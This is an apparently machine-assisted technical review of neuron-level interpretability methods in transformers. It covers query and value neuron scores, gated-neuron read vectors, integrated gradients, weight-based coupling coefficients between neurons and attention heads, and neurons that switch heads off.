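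Thousands of neurons outside the top 300 also promote the answer. Yu and Ananiadou note that the top neurons' scores add up to about as much as the scores of all neurons together, but the overall total is small only because large positive and negative scores nearly cancel. For languages in Llama-7B, the positive feed-forward scores add up to 77.4 and the overall total is 2.5, so the negative scores must add up to about −75. The top 100 neurons' scores add up to 6.4, or 8% of the positive sum. Removing these neurons can still reverse a close balance between positive and negative scores.

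### The score for query neurons

For a value neuron in a feed-forward block with read vector $r$, the score of an earlier component that added $\Delta_c$ at the same position is its share of the dot product that activates the neuron:

$$\mathrm{Query}(c) = r \cdot \Delta_c$$

Suppose a ReLU value neuron has read vector $(1, -1, 2)$, and three earlier neurons wrote $(0, 0, 1.5)$, $(2, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$. Their scores are 3, 0 and −2, so the first helps activate the value neuron, the second has no effect and the third inhibits it. If nothing else is in the stream, the scores add up to an activation of 1.

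Yu and Ananiadou leave out the nonlinear function because it usually doesn't change the order of these scores, though it does change their size. Removing the first neuron lowers the sum from 1 to −2, but the activation falls only from 1 to 0, which is a third of the neuron's score.

An attention value neuron reads from every position that its head attends to, so an earlier neuron can help it at several positions. The paper describes the score as a weighted sum over positions without defining the weights. Since the head itself weights what it reads by attention, the natural form is

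$$\mathrm{Query}(n) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_{n,j}\,(r \cdot w_n)$$

where $m_{n,j}$ is the earlier neuron's activation at position $j$, $w_n$ is its write vector, and $r$ is now a row of the head's value matrix. Even in this form, the attention weights are fixed numbers from the stored run, so the score still misses neurons that change where the head attends.

The two kinds of value neurons depended on different layers. For value neurons in feed-forward blocks, middle and later attention layers had high query scores, especially for languages, capitals and countries. Several of these layers, such as attention layers 16, 18, 19 and 21 in Llama-7B, also rank among the top layers for promoting the answer directly. For colors and numbers, feed-forward layers were at least as important as attention layers.

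Attention value neurons got most of their input from feed-forward layers, which Yu and Ananiadou describe as shallow and medium layers. This fits GPT-2 large, where feed-forward layer 0 ranks first for all six kinds of answer. In Llama-7B, however, the top ten layers for each kind of answer are all layer 12 or later, except for layer 2 for numbers, and several come after layer 20.

They also counted how many of the 1,000 neurons with the highest query scores were among the 1,000 with the highest value scores. Far more neurons were on the query list alone than on both lists until about 60% of the way through the layers, where the number on the query list alone began to drop. The two groups of feed-forward neurons therefore overlap, but most early query neurons do little to promote the answer themselves.

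Yu and Ananiadou trace one example on their project page, the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" with the answer "basketball". At "can", the last piece of "Duncan", feed-forward neuron 5005 in layer 5 is active. It helps activate attention neuron 112 in head 15 of layer 15, which promotes "basketball" and carries this information to the last position. There, the attention neuron helps activate feed-forward neuron 1674 in layer 22, whose top tokens include "Jazz", "basketball", "rock" and "hockey".

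Neuron 5005 could respond specifically to Tim Duncan, rather than to any name ending in "can", only if an earlier head had brought "Tim" and "Dun" to the position of "can". The authors consider this very likely but did not check it. Their score would not find such a head, because it starts from value neurons and goes back only one step.

### Removing the query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou removed the 1,000 shallow feed-forward neurons with the highest query scores for each prompt. The answer's probability fell by 95% in both models. Removing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.1%.

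This is strong evidence that the selected neurons matter for the answer, but weaker evidence that they matter through the mechanism the score measures. Removing them can change everything downstream, including the attention weights that the score held fixed. A neuron with a high query score supplies content to a head's value input, but its write vector may also line up with the query or key inputs of the same head or of others. If removing the neuron makes those heads attend to the wrong tokens, the answer also becomes less likely, and the result looks like support for the score.

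Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, came closer to testing the link between query and value neurons. They applied both scores in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B to questions that need two or more facts, such as which country Mark Trumbo's sport comes from. In GPT-J, they removed the top 100 query neurons from feed-forward layers 16 and 18 and counted how many value neurons were still active. The count fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18 and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, while only 12 other value neurons became inactive. Accuracy fell by 46.2% for layer 16 and 61.9% for layer 18. If the removal had damaged the whole model, we would expect more of the other value neurons to become inactive.

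The random control is also a problem because many of its neurons probably have activations near zero on any given prompt, and removing such neurons changes almost nothing. The query score includes the activation, so the top 1,000 neurons are likely to be much more active than a random set. A better control would remove 1,000 neurons that are equally active but have low query scores. The ten-neuron comparison partly addresses this problem for value neurons, since removing the most active neurons didn't lower the answer's probability. Yu and Ananiadou report no such comparison for query neurons.

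They also didn't check whether removing the 1,000 neurons harms the model in other ways. These make up 0.28% of Llama-7B's feed-forward neurons and 0.54% of GPT-2 large's. Removing a small share of neurons can do broad damage. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found 14,304 neurons, 1.044% of the total, whose removal reduced a model's success at writing code to 0% in all five programming languages tested. If the query neurons include some that the model needs for almost any task, removing them would make the answer less likely by harming the model's performance in general.

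One result counts against this explanation for Llama-7B. If the top query neurons were needed for almost everything, the same ones should rank highly on most prompts. Yu and Ananiadou counted the neurons that ranked in the top 300 on more than half of the prompts of a given kind. They found one such query neuron each for languages, capitals and countries, 39 for numbers and 44 for months. The average over all six kinds was 5.2% of the 300, compared with 14.1% for value neurons. In GPT-2 large, the averages were higher (15.7% for query neurons and 27.6% for value neurons), so general damage is a more plausible explanation there.

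Even neurons specific to one prompt could have a broader function than the label suggests. Suppose the top 1,000 for the basketball prompt include most of the neurons that represent Tim Duncan. Removing them would make "basketball" less likely, but the model might also fail to recall his nationality and team. One could test for this by removing the same neurons and asking the model other questions about him, as well as questions about other basketball players.

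### Gated neurons have two read vectors

The query score for a feed-forward value neuron is computed from that neuron's read vector. The paper's equations include only one read vector per neuron, which matches GPT-2, but Llama-7B's neurons are gated and have two. Let $g = r^{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = r^{\mathrm{in}} \cdot x$, so the activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u$.

If an earlier component adds a small vector $\Delta$ to the stream, the activation changes by approximately

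$$\Delta m \approx \left(\mathrm{Swish}'(g)\,u\; r^{\mathrm{gate}} + \mathrm{Swish}(g)\; r^{\mathrm{in}}\right) \cdot \Delta$$

The expression in parentheses acts as the neuron's read vector on this prompt. It mixes the two fixed read vectors in proportions that depend on $g$ and $u$, so neither fixed vector can replace it on every prompt.

Suppose $g$ is 1 and $u$ is 3, which gives an activation of 2.19. One earlier neuron contributed 1 to $g$ only, and another contributed 2 to $u$ only. Removing the first lowers the activation to 0, and removing the second lowers it by two thirds, to 0.73. A score that uses only the gate vector misses the second neuron, and one that uses only the linear input vector misses the first.

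The gate score also doesn't show whether a neuron raises or lowers the activation. If $u$ is −3 instead of 3, the first neuron lowers the activation from 0 to −2.19, but its gate score is still 1. Whether this helps the answer depends on the write vector. *GLUScope* (Gerstner, 2026) presents a tool that shows text examples for each of the four sign combinations of the gate and the linear input. Some neurons have quite different functions under different combinations.

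This problem affects the findings about which layers activate feed-forward value neurons in Llama-7B. It doesn't affect the 1,000-neuron experiment, which looked for neurons that activate attention value neurons, because attention value neurons have a single read vector in every model considered here. In the basketball example, the step from attention neuron 112 to feed-forward neuron 1674 involves a gated neuron, but the step before it doesn't.

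Yang and colleagues also write their equations with one read vector per neuron, although Qwen3-8B's gated neurons have two. This doesn't affect their test of the link between query and value neurons, which used GPT-J, a model with ordinary neurons. Their claims about Qwen3-8B are less secure. They report that its query layers are close to its value layers and sometimes overlap with them, and that these layers shift with the subject of the question, while GPT-J's do not. But they put GPT-J's value layers at 28 to 30, and GPT-J has only 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, so at least part of this comparison is wrong.

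Yang and colleagues then used the rankings to edit facts in the models' weights. On Qwen3-8B, editing both query and value layers gave 58.24% accuracy on questions that depended on the edited facts, compared with 20.78% for the existing method they built on. Leaving the top three query layers unedited lowered accuracy to 45.26%, and leaving the top two value layers unedited lowered it to 34.68%. These results suggest that the rankings are useful for choosing layers, but they don't show that the individual query neurons are the right ones, because the edits change a whole layer's write vectors.

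### Reading query neurons as words

Vocabulary projection works much better for value neurons than for query neurons. Yu and Ananiadou found that most of the recurring value neurons had top tokens related to the predicted word, but only a few query neurons did. Neuron 2947 in layer 0 of GPT-2 large is one of those few, but its top tokens, which include "Lion", "Bull", "Liver", "riot" and "Gladiator", don't have a clear theme.

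The way the scores work partly explains this difference. A value neuron gets a high score for raising the answer's probability through the unembedding matrix. Vocabulary projection uses the same matrix, so the answer tends to appear near the top of the neuron's list of projected words. The query score compares an earlier neuron's write vector with a later neuron's read vector, and it doesn't favor directions that the unembedding matrix turns into relevant words.

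On their project page, Yu and Ananiadou suggest that most query neurons are "hidden-interpretable", meaning that readable words appear once an attention head transforms the neuron's output. To see these words, one projects $W_{OV}\,w_n$ onto the vocabulary instead of $w_n$. They list neuron 5005 from the basketball example as hidden-interpretable, with "basketball", "NBA" and "Jazz" among its top tokens.

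The pair's follow-up paper, *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2024), describes a similar process for sums. Shallow feed-forward neurons first produce hidden-interpretable features. Shallow attention layers then turn these into directly readable features and move them to the last position, where later neurons use them to make the prediction.

To see which neurons depended on an attention head, they disabled the head and compared the neurons before and after on the same problem, a step the original method lacks. They also compared sums that need a carry, such as 15 + 37, with sums that don't, such as 15 + 32. They concluded that disabling certain heads makes the model lose its memory of one-digit operations. Because the model runs again with the head disabled, the before-and-after comparison can detect indirect effects that the static scores miss.

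However, a write vector is harder to interpret after it passes through a head, because a head that mostly writes sports words will turn many different inputs into sports words. The word "basketball" would be stronger evidence about neuron 5005 if the write vectors of other active neurons gave unrelated words when passed through the same head.

There is some evidence that readability predicts a neuron's importance beyond its score. Yang and colleagues removed 27 neurons whose top tokens included the right answer to the same prompt, "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", and accuracy over 1,000 samples fell to 3.2%. When they removed 27 neurons with high importance scores but no readable connection to the answer, accuracy stayed at 59.4%. The test used a single prompt, and they don't say whether the two sets had equally high scores, so the readable neurons may have had higher scores.

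### Knowledge neurons and other gradient-based scores

Before Yu and Ananiadou, the best-known way to find the neurons behind a fact used gradients. In 2021 Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for feed-forward neurons they found with a method called integrated gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes with a small change in a neuron's activation. Integrated gradients averages this rate over values from zero to the neuron's actual activation.

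Averaging the gradient matters when the answer is already very likely. Suppose the answer competes with one other token. When a neuron's activation is 0, the answer's logit is 3 lower than the other token's, and each unit of activation raises it by 2 relative to the other's. At an activation of 4, the answer's logit is 5 higher, so its probability is 0.993. Without the neuron, the probability would be 0.047, so the neuron contributes 0.946. But near an activation of 4, small changes in activation barely affect the probability, so multiplying the activation by the gradient there gives only 0.053. Averaging the gradient over activations from 0 to 4 before multiplying gives 0.946.

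*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) still uses this method, to find neurons that promote brand names. In the notation used here, its score for a neuron with actual activation $\bar m$ is

$$A = \bar m \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial \log p(t)}{\partial m}\right|_{m = \alpha \bar m} d\alpha$$

A brand name often has several tokens, so the paper computes the score for each token, given the tokens before it, and adds the scores. Yu and Ananiadou tested only single-token answers, but one could extend their score to longer answers in the same way.

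*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the version that takes less compute, the activation times the gradient at that activation. It justifies this as a first-order approximation to the effect of setting the neuron to zero, which would take too much compute to measure for every neuron. As the example shows, the approximation can be poor when the answer is nearly certain. The paper then keeps only each neuron's highest score across token positions, so the final ranking doesn't show where in the prompt the neuron mattered.

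In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) score neurons using a concept instead of individual prompts. They average GPT-2 large's last-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful sentences, feed the average back into the model as if it were a token's embedding, and remove each feed-forward neuron in turn. A neuron's score is the total change in the log probabilities of a list of hate-related words, computed by sending the changed block's output straight to the final normalisation and the output layer. This requires one computation per neuron instead of one for every neuron on every prompt, and they report that it outperforms most of the methods they compared it with.

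The result is closer to a list of value neurons than of query neurons, because the shortcut to the output layer leaves out any effect on later neurons. The score also sums absolute changes, so a neuron that suppresses hateful words can rank as high as one that promotes them. The early layers receive a last-layer vector as input, which is unlike anything they normally process, so their neurons may respond differently than they would to an actual hateful sentence.

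Unlike all the static scores described here, gradients through the whole model include every route from a neuron to the answer, even those through the query and key inputs of later heads, so they can detect a neuron that redirects attention. But they add up the contributions of all the routes into one number, so a neuron that makes a head attend to "Duncan" can get the same score as one that supplies the basketball information the head moves from there.

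## Can the weights show which input of an attention head a neuron feeds?

Gradients add up a neuron's effects through a later head's query, key and value inputs, but the head has separate weights for each input. One can use these weights to calculate how well the neuron's write vector matches each input, without running the model on any text.

Wang made this calculation for every possible connection in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. On one consumer graphics card, it took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for the largest model.

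### The coupling coefficient

Elhage and colleagues used "composition scores" to measure how well one head reads what another head wrote. Wang extends the score to any component that writes to the residual stream and any component that reads from it, and calls it the coupling coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

Here $W$ is the writer's matrix, $R$ is the reader's matrix, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how much of the writer's output gets through the reader. Dividing by the two norms removes the effect of the matrices' scale, so $C$ lies between 0 and 1.

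For a neuron, $W$ is simply the write vector $w$. The reader's matrix depends on which input of the head one asks about:

$$C_{\mathrm{query}} = \frac{\|W_{QK}^\top w\|}{\|W_{QK}\|_F\,\|w\|}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{key}} = \frac{\|W_{QK}\, w\|}{\|W_{QK}\|_F\,\|w\|}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{value}} = \frac{\|W_{OV}\, w\|}{\|W_{OV}\|_F\,\|w\|}$$

The query and key forms share a matrix because the head's score for two positions, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, depends on the residual stream at both. If a neuron is active at position $j$, the token the head may attend to, the neuron's output vector multiplies the matrix from the right. If it is active at position $i$, where the head adds its output, the neuron's output vector multiplies the matrix from the left, which is why the query form has a transpose.

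Rewriting a head's coordinates changes none of the three forms. This is an advantage over Yu and Ananiadou's query score, which uses a single row of the value matrix for an attention neuron and so depends on those coordinates.

### Why the key-side score includes the query matrix

A neuron with activation $m$ and write vector $w$ changes a head's key by $m\,W_K w$. This change affects attention only if the head's queries can match it, so comparing the write vector with the key matrix alone is not enough. Wang's key-side form therefore also multiplies $W_K w$ by the transposed query matrix.

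A head of width 2 on a stream of width 4 shows the difference. Suppose its matrices are

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its output matrix leaves the length of a vector unchanged. Neuron A has the write vector $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and neuron B has $(0, 0, 0, 1)$.

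The key matrix maps neuron A's write vector to $(1, 0)$, and the transposed query matrix maps this to $(3, 0, 0, 0)$, which has length 3. The norm of $W_{QK}$ is $\sqrt{9+1} \approx 3.16$, so the key-side coupling is 3 / 3.16, or 0.95. The value matrix maps the same write vector to $(0, 1)$, which has length 1. The norm of $W_{OV}$ is 3, so the value-side coupling is 0.33. The query matrix maps the third direction of the stream to zero, so the query-side coupling is 0.

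| | Query side | Key side | Value side | Key matrix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.71 |

The last column is the score from using $W_K$ as the reader's matrix. The two neurons have the same score, but their effects on attention can differ a lot. If the stream at the head's own position is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, the query is $(3, 1)$. One unit of neuron A's output then adds 3 to the token's attention score, before division by the square root of the head's width, and one unit of neuron B's output adds 1.

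The score from the key matrix alone also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we multiply the second coordinate of every key by 3 and divide the second coordinate of every query by 3, the head behaves exactly as before. But this score is now 0.32 for neuron A and 0.95 for neuron B, so their order has reversed. The full key-side coupling stays at 0.95 for A and 0.32 for B.

### What counts as a high score

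Wang proves that if the writer or the reader is turned in a random direction, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. A head's matrix reads several perpendicular directions, some more strongly than others. For a neuron, $C^2$ is a weighted average of the fraction of the write vector's squared length along each of these directions, and for a random vector that fraction averages $1/d$ along any direction.

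The chance level is therefore 1/4 for $C^2$ in the small example, or 0.5 for $C$. Neuron A is well above it on the key side and below it on the value side. In GPT-2 small, where the stream has 768 dimensions, the chance level is 0.0013 for $C^2$, or about 0.036 for $C$.

The highest possible score is often far below 1. A neuron writes in a single direction, but a head in GPT-2 small can read up to 64 directions. If a head read all 64 equally strongly, a write vector lying entirely within them would have a $C$ of only 0.125. This would still be a very strong match, because its $C^2$ would be 0.0156, while random write vectors would give a $C^2$ of about 0.0013 with a standard deviation of 0.0002.

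A head that reads mostly one direction can give much higher scores. A head's query-key product may be concentrated on a few directions while its value-output product is spread over many, so a neuron with a key-side coupling of 0.2 and a value-side coupling of 0.1 is not necessarily more of a key-side neuron. Comparing each score with the chance level and spread for its matrix is safer, and Wang does this with a standardized score.

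### The census of head pairs

Wang's main results concern one head writing to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs of a head and a head in a later layer. Each pair has three scores, one for each input of the later head. Wang counted how many were at least two standard deviations above or below the chance level:

| Input of the later head | GPT-2 small, above | GPT-2 small, below | Pythia-6.9B, above | Pythia-6.9B, below |
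|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% | 84% | 4% |
| Query | 61% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
| Value | 25% | 65% | 31% | 50% |

In a randomly initialized model with GPT-2 small's shape, only about 2% of pairs score above chance and 2% below for each input, so training produces nearly all of this structure. In Pythia-160m, the above-chance scores appeared earlier in training than the below-chance ones. After 1,000 steps, 61% of pairs were above chance on the key side and none were below. On the value side, the share below chance rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 63% at the end of training.

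In all seven models, more pairs are below chance than above it on the value side. The outputs of earlier heads tend to line up with the directions that determine where later heads attend, and to avoid the directions that later heads copy. Wang leaves the reason open. These percentages only measure the outputs of attention heads, so they don't show that feed-forward neurons are also more often query-side or key-side than value-side.

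A score above chance is also weak evidence of a connection. Averaged over the three inputs, 47% of the scores in GPT-2 small are above chance, partly because trained components don't use the stream's directions evenly. To find unusually strong connections, Wang compares each score with those of other head pairs for the same input and the same distance in layers, and sets the expected share of false discoveries at 5%. This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 scores.

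These 1,051 connections link 717 pairs of heads, and 326 of those pairs connect through more than one input. If the three inputs were selected independently at the same overall rate, we would expect about 38 such pairs. So even among the strongest connections, a head that feeds another's key may well feed its query or value too.

### Neurons as writers

The map of GPT-2 small also includes 7.3 million scores for neurons writing to later heads. Wang ran one experiment to test these scores, using induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The model read 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Wang measured induction as the drop in the model's average prediction error from the original to the copy.

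For each of the five heads that showed the clearest induction behavior, Wang ranked neurons by the sum of their squared couplings to the head's three inputs. Of the 200 highest-ranked neurons for each head, between 76 and 142 were in layer 4, which also contains the head that gives the induction heads information about the previous token. Neurons had fairly weak couplings to the induction heads. Four of the five ranked among the bottom three of the 12 heads in their layer for the strength of their top neuron connections.

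Wang then replaced the selected neurons' outputs with their averages and compared the result with removing random neurons from the same layers:

| Model | Neurons removed | Induction lost | Lost with random neurons (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 1,000 | 37.1% | 5.1% |

The result for 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 small is good evidence that the scores identify neurons that matter for induction. The prediction error on ordinary text rose by only 0.11 nats, compared with 0.05 for the random neurons, so general damage is unlikely to explain the lost induction. (A nat is a unit of log probability; an increase of 0.11 means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average.) In Pythia-160m, the error on ordinary text rose by 1.42 nats, compared with 0.09 for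 the random neurons, so much of the lost induction there could come from general damage.

But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the weights can separate a neuron's roles. The ranking adds the query-side, key-side and value-side scores together, and removing a neuron removes its effect on every later component, not just on the five induction heads. The loss of induction would look the same whether the selected neurons were all value-side or all key-side. Wang acknowledges that the neuron-level part of the map remains largely untested, and suggests that factual recall would be a better test because it depends more on feed-forward blocks.

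The same formula applies to one neuron writing to another, where $C$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the first neuron's write vector and the second's read vector. This is close to the score that Yu and Ananiadou use to find query neurons for a feed-forward value neuron, without the activation and the lengths of the vectors. (Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, also matched neurons' write vectors with other neurons' read vectors, and found some that erase or preserve information in the stream.)

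Of the 623 million such pairs in GPT-2 small, Wang found 140,927 with a cosine of at least 0.2, which is only about one in 4,400 but far more than the 14 or so expected by chance. The activations of connected neurons also tend to be correlated. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation was 0.31 for the most strongly aligned pairs, those with a cosine of at least 0.5, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

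### What the scores leave out

Wang describes the map as showing potential connections, not which ones the model uses on a given input. One reason is that the scores don't include the neuron's activation. A neuron with high key-side coupling has no effect when its activation is zero.

The scores also leave out the query that the head forms on a given prompt, because the coupling coefficient describes only the queries that the head's weights favor. In the small example, neuron A has three times the key-side coupling of neuron B. But if the stream at the head's own position is $(0, 5, 0, 0)$, the query is $(0, 5)$, so neuron A has no effect on the attention score and neuron B adds 5.

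The coupling scores also have no sign. A neuron that makes a head attend more to a token can have the same score as one that makes it attend less, because reversing the write vector doesn't change its length after multiplication. On the query side, a high coupling score doesn't guarantee a change in attention. For example, a neuron that adds 2 to every token's attention score leaves the attention weights unchanged.

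Layer normalisation is less of a problem. Wang includes its fixed part in the readers' matrices. The divisor rescales everything a head reads at one position by the same factor, so it changes the size of the neurons' effects but not their ranking for a given head.

### Neurons that turn a head off

The best-documented query-side neurons control whether a head does anything. On some prompts, many heads give nearly all their attention to the first token. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, proposed that this effectively turns a head off, and that some neurons control whether it happens.

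They studied GPT-2 models in which a special marker always comes first. The marker can't attend to any other position, so its key and value are the same on every prompt and contain no information about the text. In their copy of GPT-2 medium, the median head's output for the marker is 19.4 times smaller than its average output for other tokens. A head that attends only to the marker therefore adds very little to the residual stream.

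Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 2 and each of four other tokens a score of 1. The first token's attention weight is 0.40, and the others share 0.60. If a neuron raises the first token's score to 5, that token's weight rises to 0.93 and the others share 0.07. The head still attends to the other four tokens in the same proportions relative to each other, but the amount it moves from them shrinks to about a ninth of what it was.

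To find such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a score for each pair of a neuron and a later head:

$$h = (W_Q w) \cdot k_{\mathrm{first}}$$

Here $w$ is the neuron's write vector scaled to length 1, and $k_{\mathrm{first}}$ is the head's key for the first token. The score measures how much the neuron's output raises the first token's attention score, leaving aside the division by the square root of the head's width. It avoids two of the coupling coefficient's weaknesses, because it has a sign and uses a key that is present on every prompt. A positive score suggests that the neuron makes the head less active, and a negative score suggests the opposite.

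But the score covers only the first token. A neuron that raises the first token's attention score by 3 has no effect on the attention pattern if it raises every other token's attention score by 3 as well. Gurnee and colleagues call their score a heuristic and checked it by running the model.

They chose neuron 3594 in layer 4, which has the highest score in its layer for head 0 of layer 5. For a random sample of tokens in the second half of each text, they removed the neuron's output from the input of this head alone, at the current position. When the neuron had been active, removing it lowered the head's attention to the first token and increased the size of the head's output, as one would expect if the neuron helps turn the head off.

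The experiment is much more specific than removing a neuron altogether, because it directly changes only one head's input. It doesn't isolate the query completely, since the head's input at the current position also determines that position's key and value. But the keys and values of all earlier tokens, including the first, stay the same. Given this and the neuron's high score, the query is by far the most likely route.

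The appendix of *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* shows five more pairs. Three neurons in layer 14 act on head 8 of layer 15, a neuron in layer 19 acts on a head in layer 20, and a neuron in layer 20 acts on a head in layer 22. The examples include both neurons that activate heads and neurons that deactivate them. The paper doesn't report how many of the model's 98,304 neurons work this way, and its experiments on this mechanism measure the head's attention and output, not the effect on the model's predictions.

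Yu and Ananiadou's query score can miss neurons like neuron 3594 because the score holds the attention weights fixed. Removing this neuron could make the right answer more or less likely, depending on whether the head moves helpful or unhelpful information.

### From a head's weights to the neurons that read it

One can also start from the heads and ask which neurons respond to their output. Gibson (2025) did this for the first layer of GPT-2 small in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, looking for neurons that respond to the general character of a text, such as its topic or variety of English. The coupling coefficient can show that a neuron reads a head's output, but not which words in the text activate the neuron.

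The first layer is a good place to start because its heads read only embeddings and position vectors, so the model's weights determine what a head would read from any token in the vocabulary. The attention weights are harder to determine from them because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole text.

Gibson gets around this with six heads that spread their attention over many tokens and depend only weakly on which tokens those are. For such heads, the sum in the denominator stays fairly stable from one text to another. One can therefore measure it once, on a single "calibration text", and reuse the result. Leaving normalisation aside, the six heads' contribution to neuron $k$ is then approximately

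$$z_k \approx \sum_j p_j\, c_k(t_j), \qquad c_k(t) = \sum_h \frac{a_h(t)}{D_h}\; r_k \cdot W_{OV}^h\, e_t$$

The factor $p_j$ is the share of attention that position $j$ would get if all tokens were the same. For head $h$, $a_h(t)$ is the factor by which token $t$ raises or lowers that share, $D_h$ is the denominator from the calibration text, and $W_{OV}^h\, e_t$ is what the head writes after reading the token's embedding $e_t$. The dot product of this output with the neuron's read vector $r_k$ gives the effect on the neuron.

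Every token in the vocabulary thus has a fixed number $c_k(t)$ for each neuron, and the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers show what the neuron responds to. For neuron 704, the highest include "British", "London", "favour" and "centre", and the lowest include "color", "center", "Texas" and "baseball", so the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Gibson could not have found it by looking for active neurons on the calibration text, because it was not active there.

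To check the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts with the current token replaced by "the", and compared the six heads' actual contribution to each selected neuron with the predicted contribution. The median correlation was 0.95, and the approximation left about 14% of the variance unexplained. It was less accurate on texts with an unusual share of common words such as "the" and "of". For example, it consistently underestimated the heads' contribution on the Bible for a neuron that responds to religious texts.

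The test measured only the input from six heads. The neuron's activation also depends on the current token and the other heads. The method also requires knowing exactly what is in the stream, which is possible only in the first layer. In later layers, the stream contains the outputs of earlier blocks, which depend on the text in ways we can't determine from the weights alone.

Rotary position encoding also makes the weights harder to interpret because, as Gibson points out, a head could favor one token over another at some positions and do the opposite at others. The query-side and key-side coupling coefficients have the same problem because Wang uses a single query-key product for each head, even in the rotary Pythia models. A neuron there could be strongly key-side for nearby tokens and hardly key-side at all for distant ones, and its coupling coefficient wouldn't show this.

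### Do deep heads need value-side neurons?

Wang's census found that earlier heads avoid the value input more often than the query or key input. In the models that He and colleagues trained, the last third of layers compute value vectors from the token embedding alone. A neuron in an earlier layer can still change where the heads in those layers attend, but it can't be value-side for any of them.

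Other versions of the 12-layer model show where the stream matters for value vectors:

| Source of the value vectors | Layers changed | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, as usual | none | 0.854 |
| First layer's value vector | all 12 | 0.872 |
| First layer's value vector | last 4 | 0.849 |
| Token embedding | last 4 | 0.845 |
| Token embedding plus residual stream | last 4 | 0.845 |

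The first layer's value vector also contains no context, since that layer reads only embeddings. Using it in every layer made the model worse, so the earlier layers seem to need value vectors with context. In the last four layers, using both the stream and the token embedding was no better than using the token embedding alone. When the model could learn the weight of each source, the stream's weight fell to almost zero in several of these layers.

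The result held up in a larger test. He and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with 780 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, storing the deep layers' value vectors in a lookup table with one entry per token. The model had a lower loss and a higher average score on 21 benchmarks than a standard model trained on the same number of tokens.

Models can therefore do without value-side neurons for their deepest heads if they train without them from the start. A standard model may still use them. In Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou rank attention layer 23, which is in the last third of the layers, first for three kinds of answer, and their query neurons for attention neurons are value-side. He and colleagues changed only the value vectors, so their experiments don't show whether deep queries and keys could also do without the residual stream.

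## Why can one neuron act on a head's query, key and value at once?

When a feed-forward neuron is active, it adds a single vector to the residual stream. A later head multiplies the stream by its query, key and value matrices, so the neuron's write vector passes through all three. The neuron would leave the head's key unchanged, for example, only if its write vector were at right angles to every direction the key matrix reads. In GPT-2 small, each matrix reads up to 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and a random vector has on average a twelfth of its squared length in any given 64-dimensional subspace. A neuron therefore normally affects all three, and a label such as "key-side" can only mean that its effect on the key matters more than its effects on the query and value.

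### The four parts of an attention score

A head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ depends on the stream at both positions, and the neuron may be active at both. Wang derives an exact split of the score for the case where the writer is another head, and the same algebra works for a neuron. Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the neuron's activations at the two positions, $w$ its write vector, and $\bar x_i$ and $\bar x_j$ everything else in the stream. Substituting $x_i = \bar x_i + m_i w$ and $x_j = \bar x_j + m_j w$ into the score gives

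$$\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \underbrace{\bar x_i^\top W_{QK}\,\bar x_j}_{\text{neither}} + \underbrace{m_j\,\bar x_i^\top W_{QK}\,w}_{\text{key side}} + \underbrace{m_i\,w^\top W_{QK}\,\bar x_j}_{\text{query side}} + \underbrace{m_i m_j\,w^\top W_{QK}\,w}_{\text{both}}$$

The key-side part matches the neuron's output at the attended token with everything else at the attending token. The query-side part matches the neuron's output at the attending token with everything else at the attended token. The last part matches the neuron's output at one token with its own output at the other. If the neuron is active only at the attended token, $m_i$ is zero and only the key-side part remains. All the parts can be present if the neuron is active at both tokens, or if a token attends to itself.

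The neuron also changes what the head moves from $j$ to $i$, by adding the value-side term

$$a_{ij}\,m_j\,W_{OV}\,w$$

The split leaves out normalisation and covers only direct effects. If a component between the neuron and the head responds to the neuron, its output counts as part of $\bar x_i$ or $\bar x_j$.

### Why the parts don't add up

Suppose a head of width 1 has a query of 2, and the two tokens it can attend to have keys of 1 and 0. A neuron then adds 1 to the query and 1 to the first token's key. The first token's score rises from 2 × 1 = 2 to 3 × 2 = 6. Of this increase, 1 comes from the change to the query alone, 2 from the change to the key alone, and 1 from the product of the two changes. The second token's score stays at 0 because its key is still 0.

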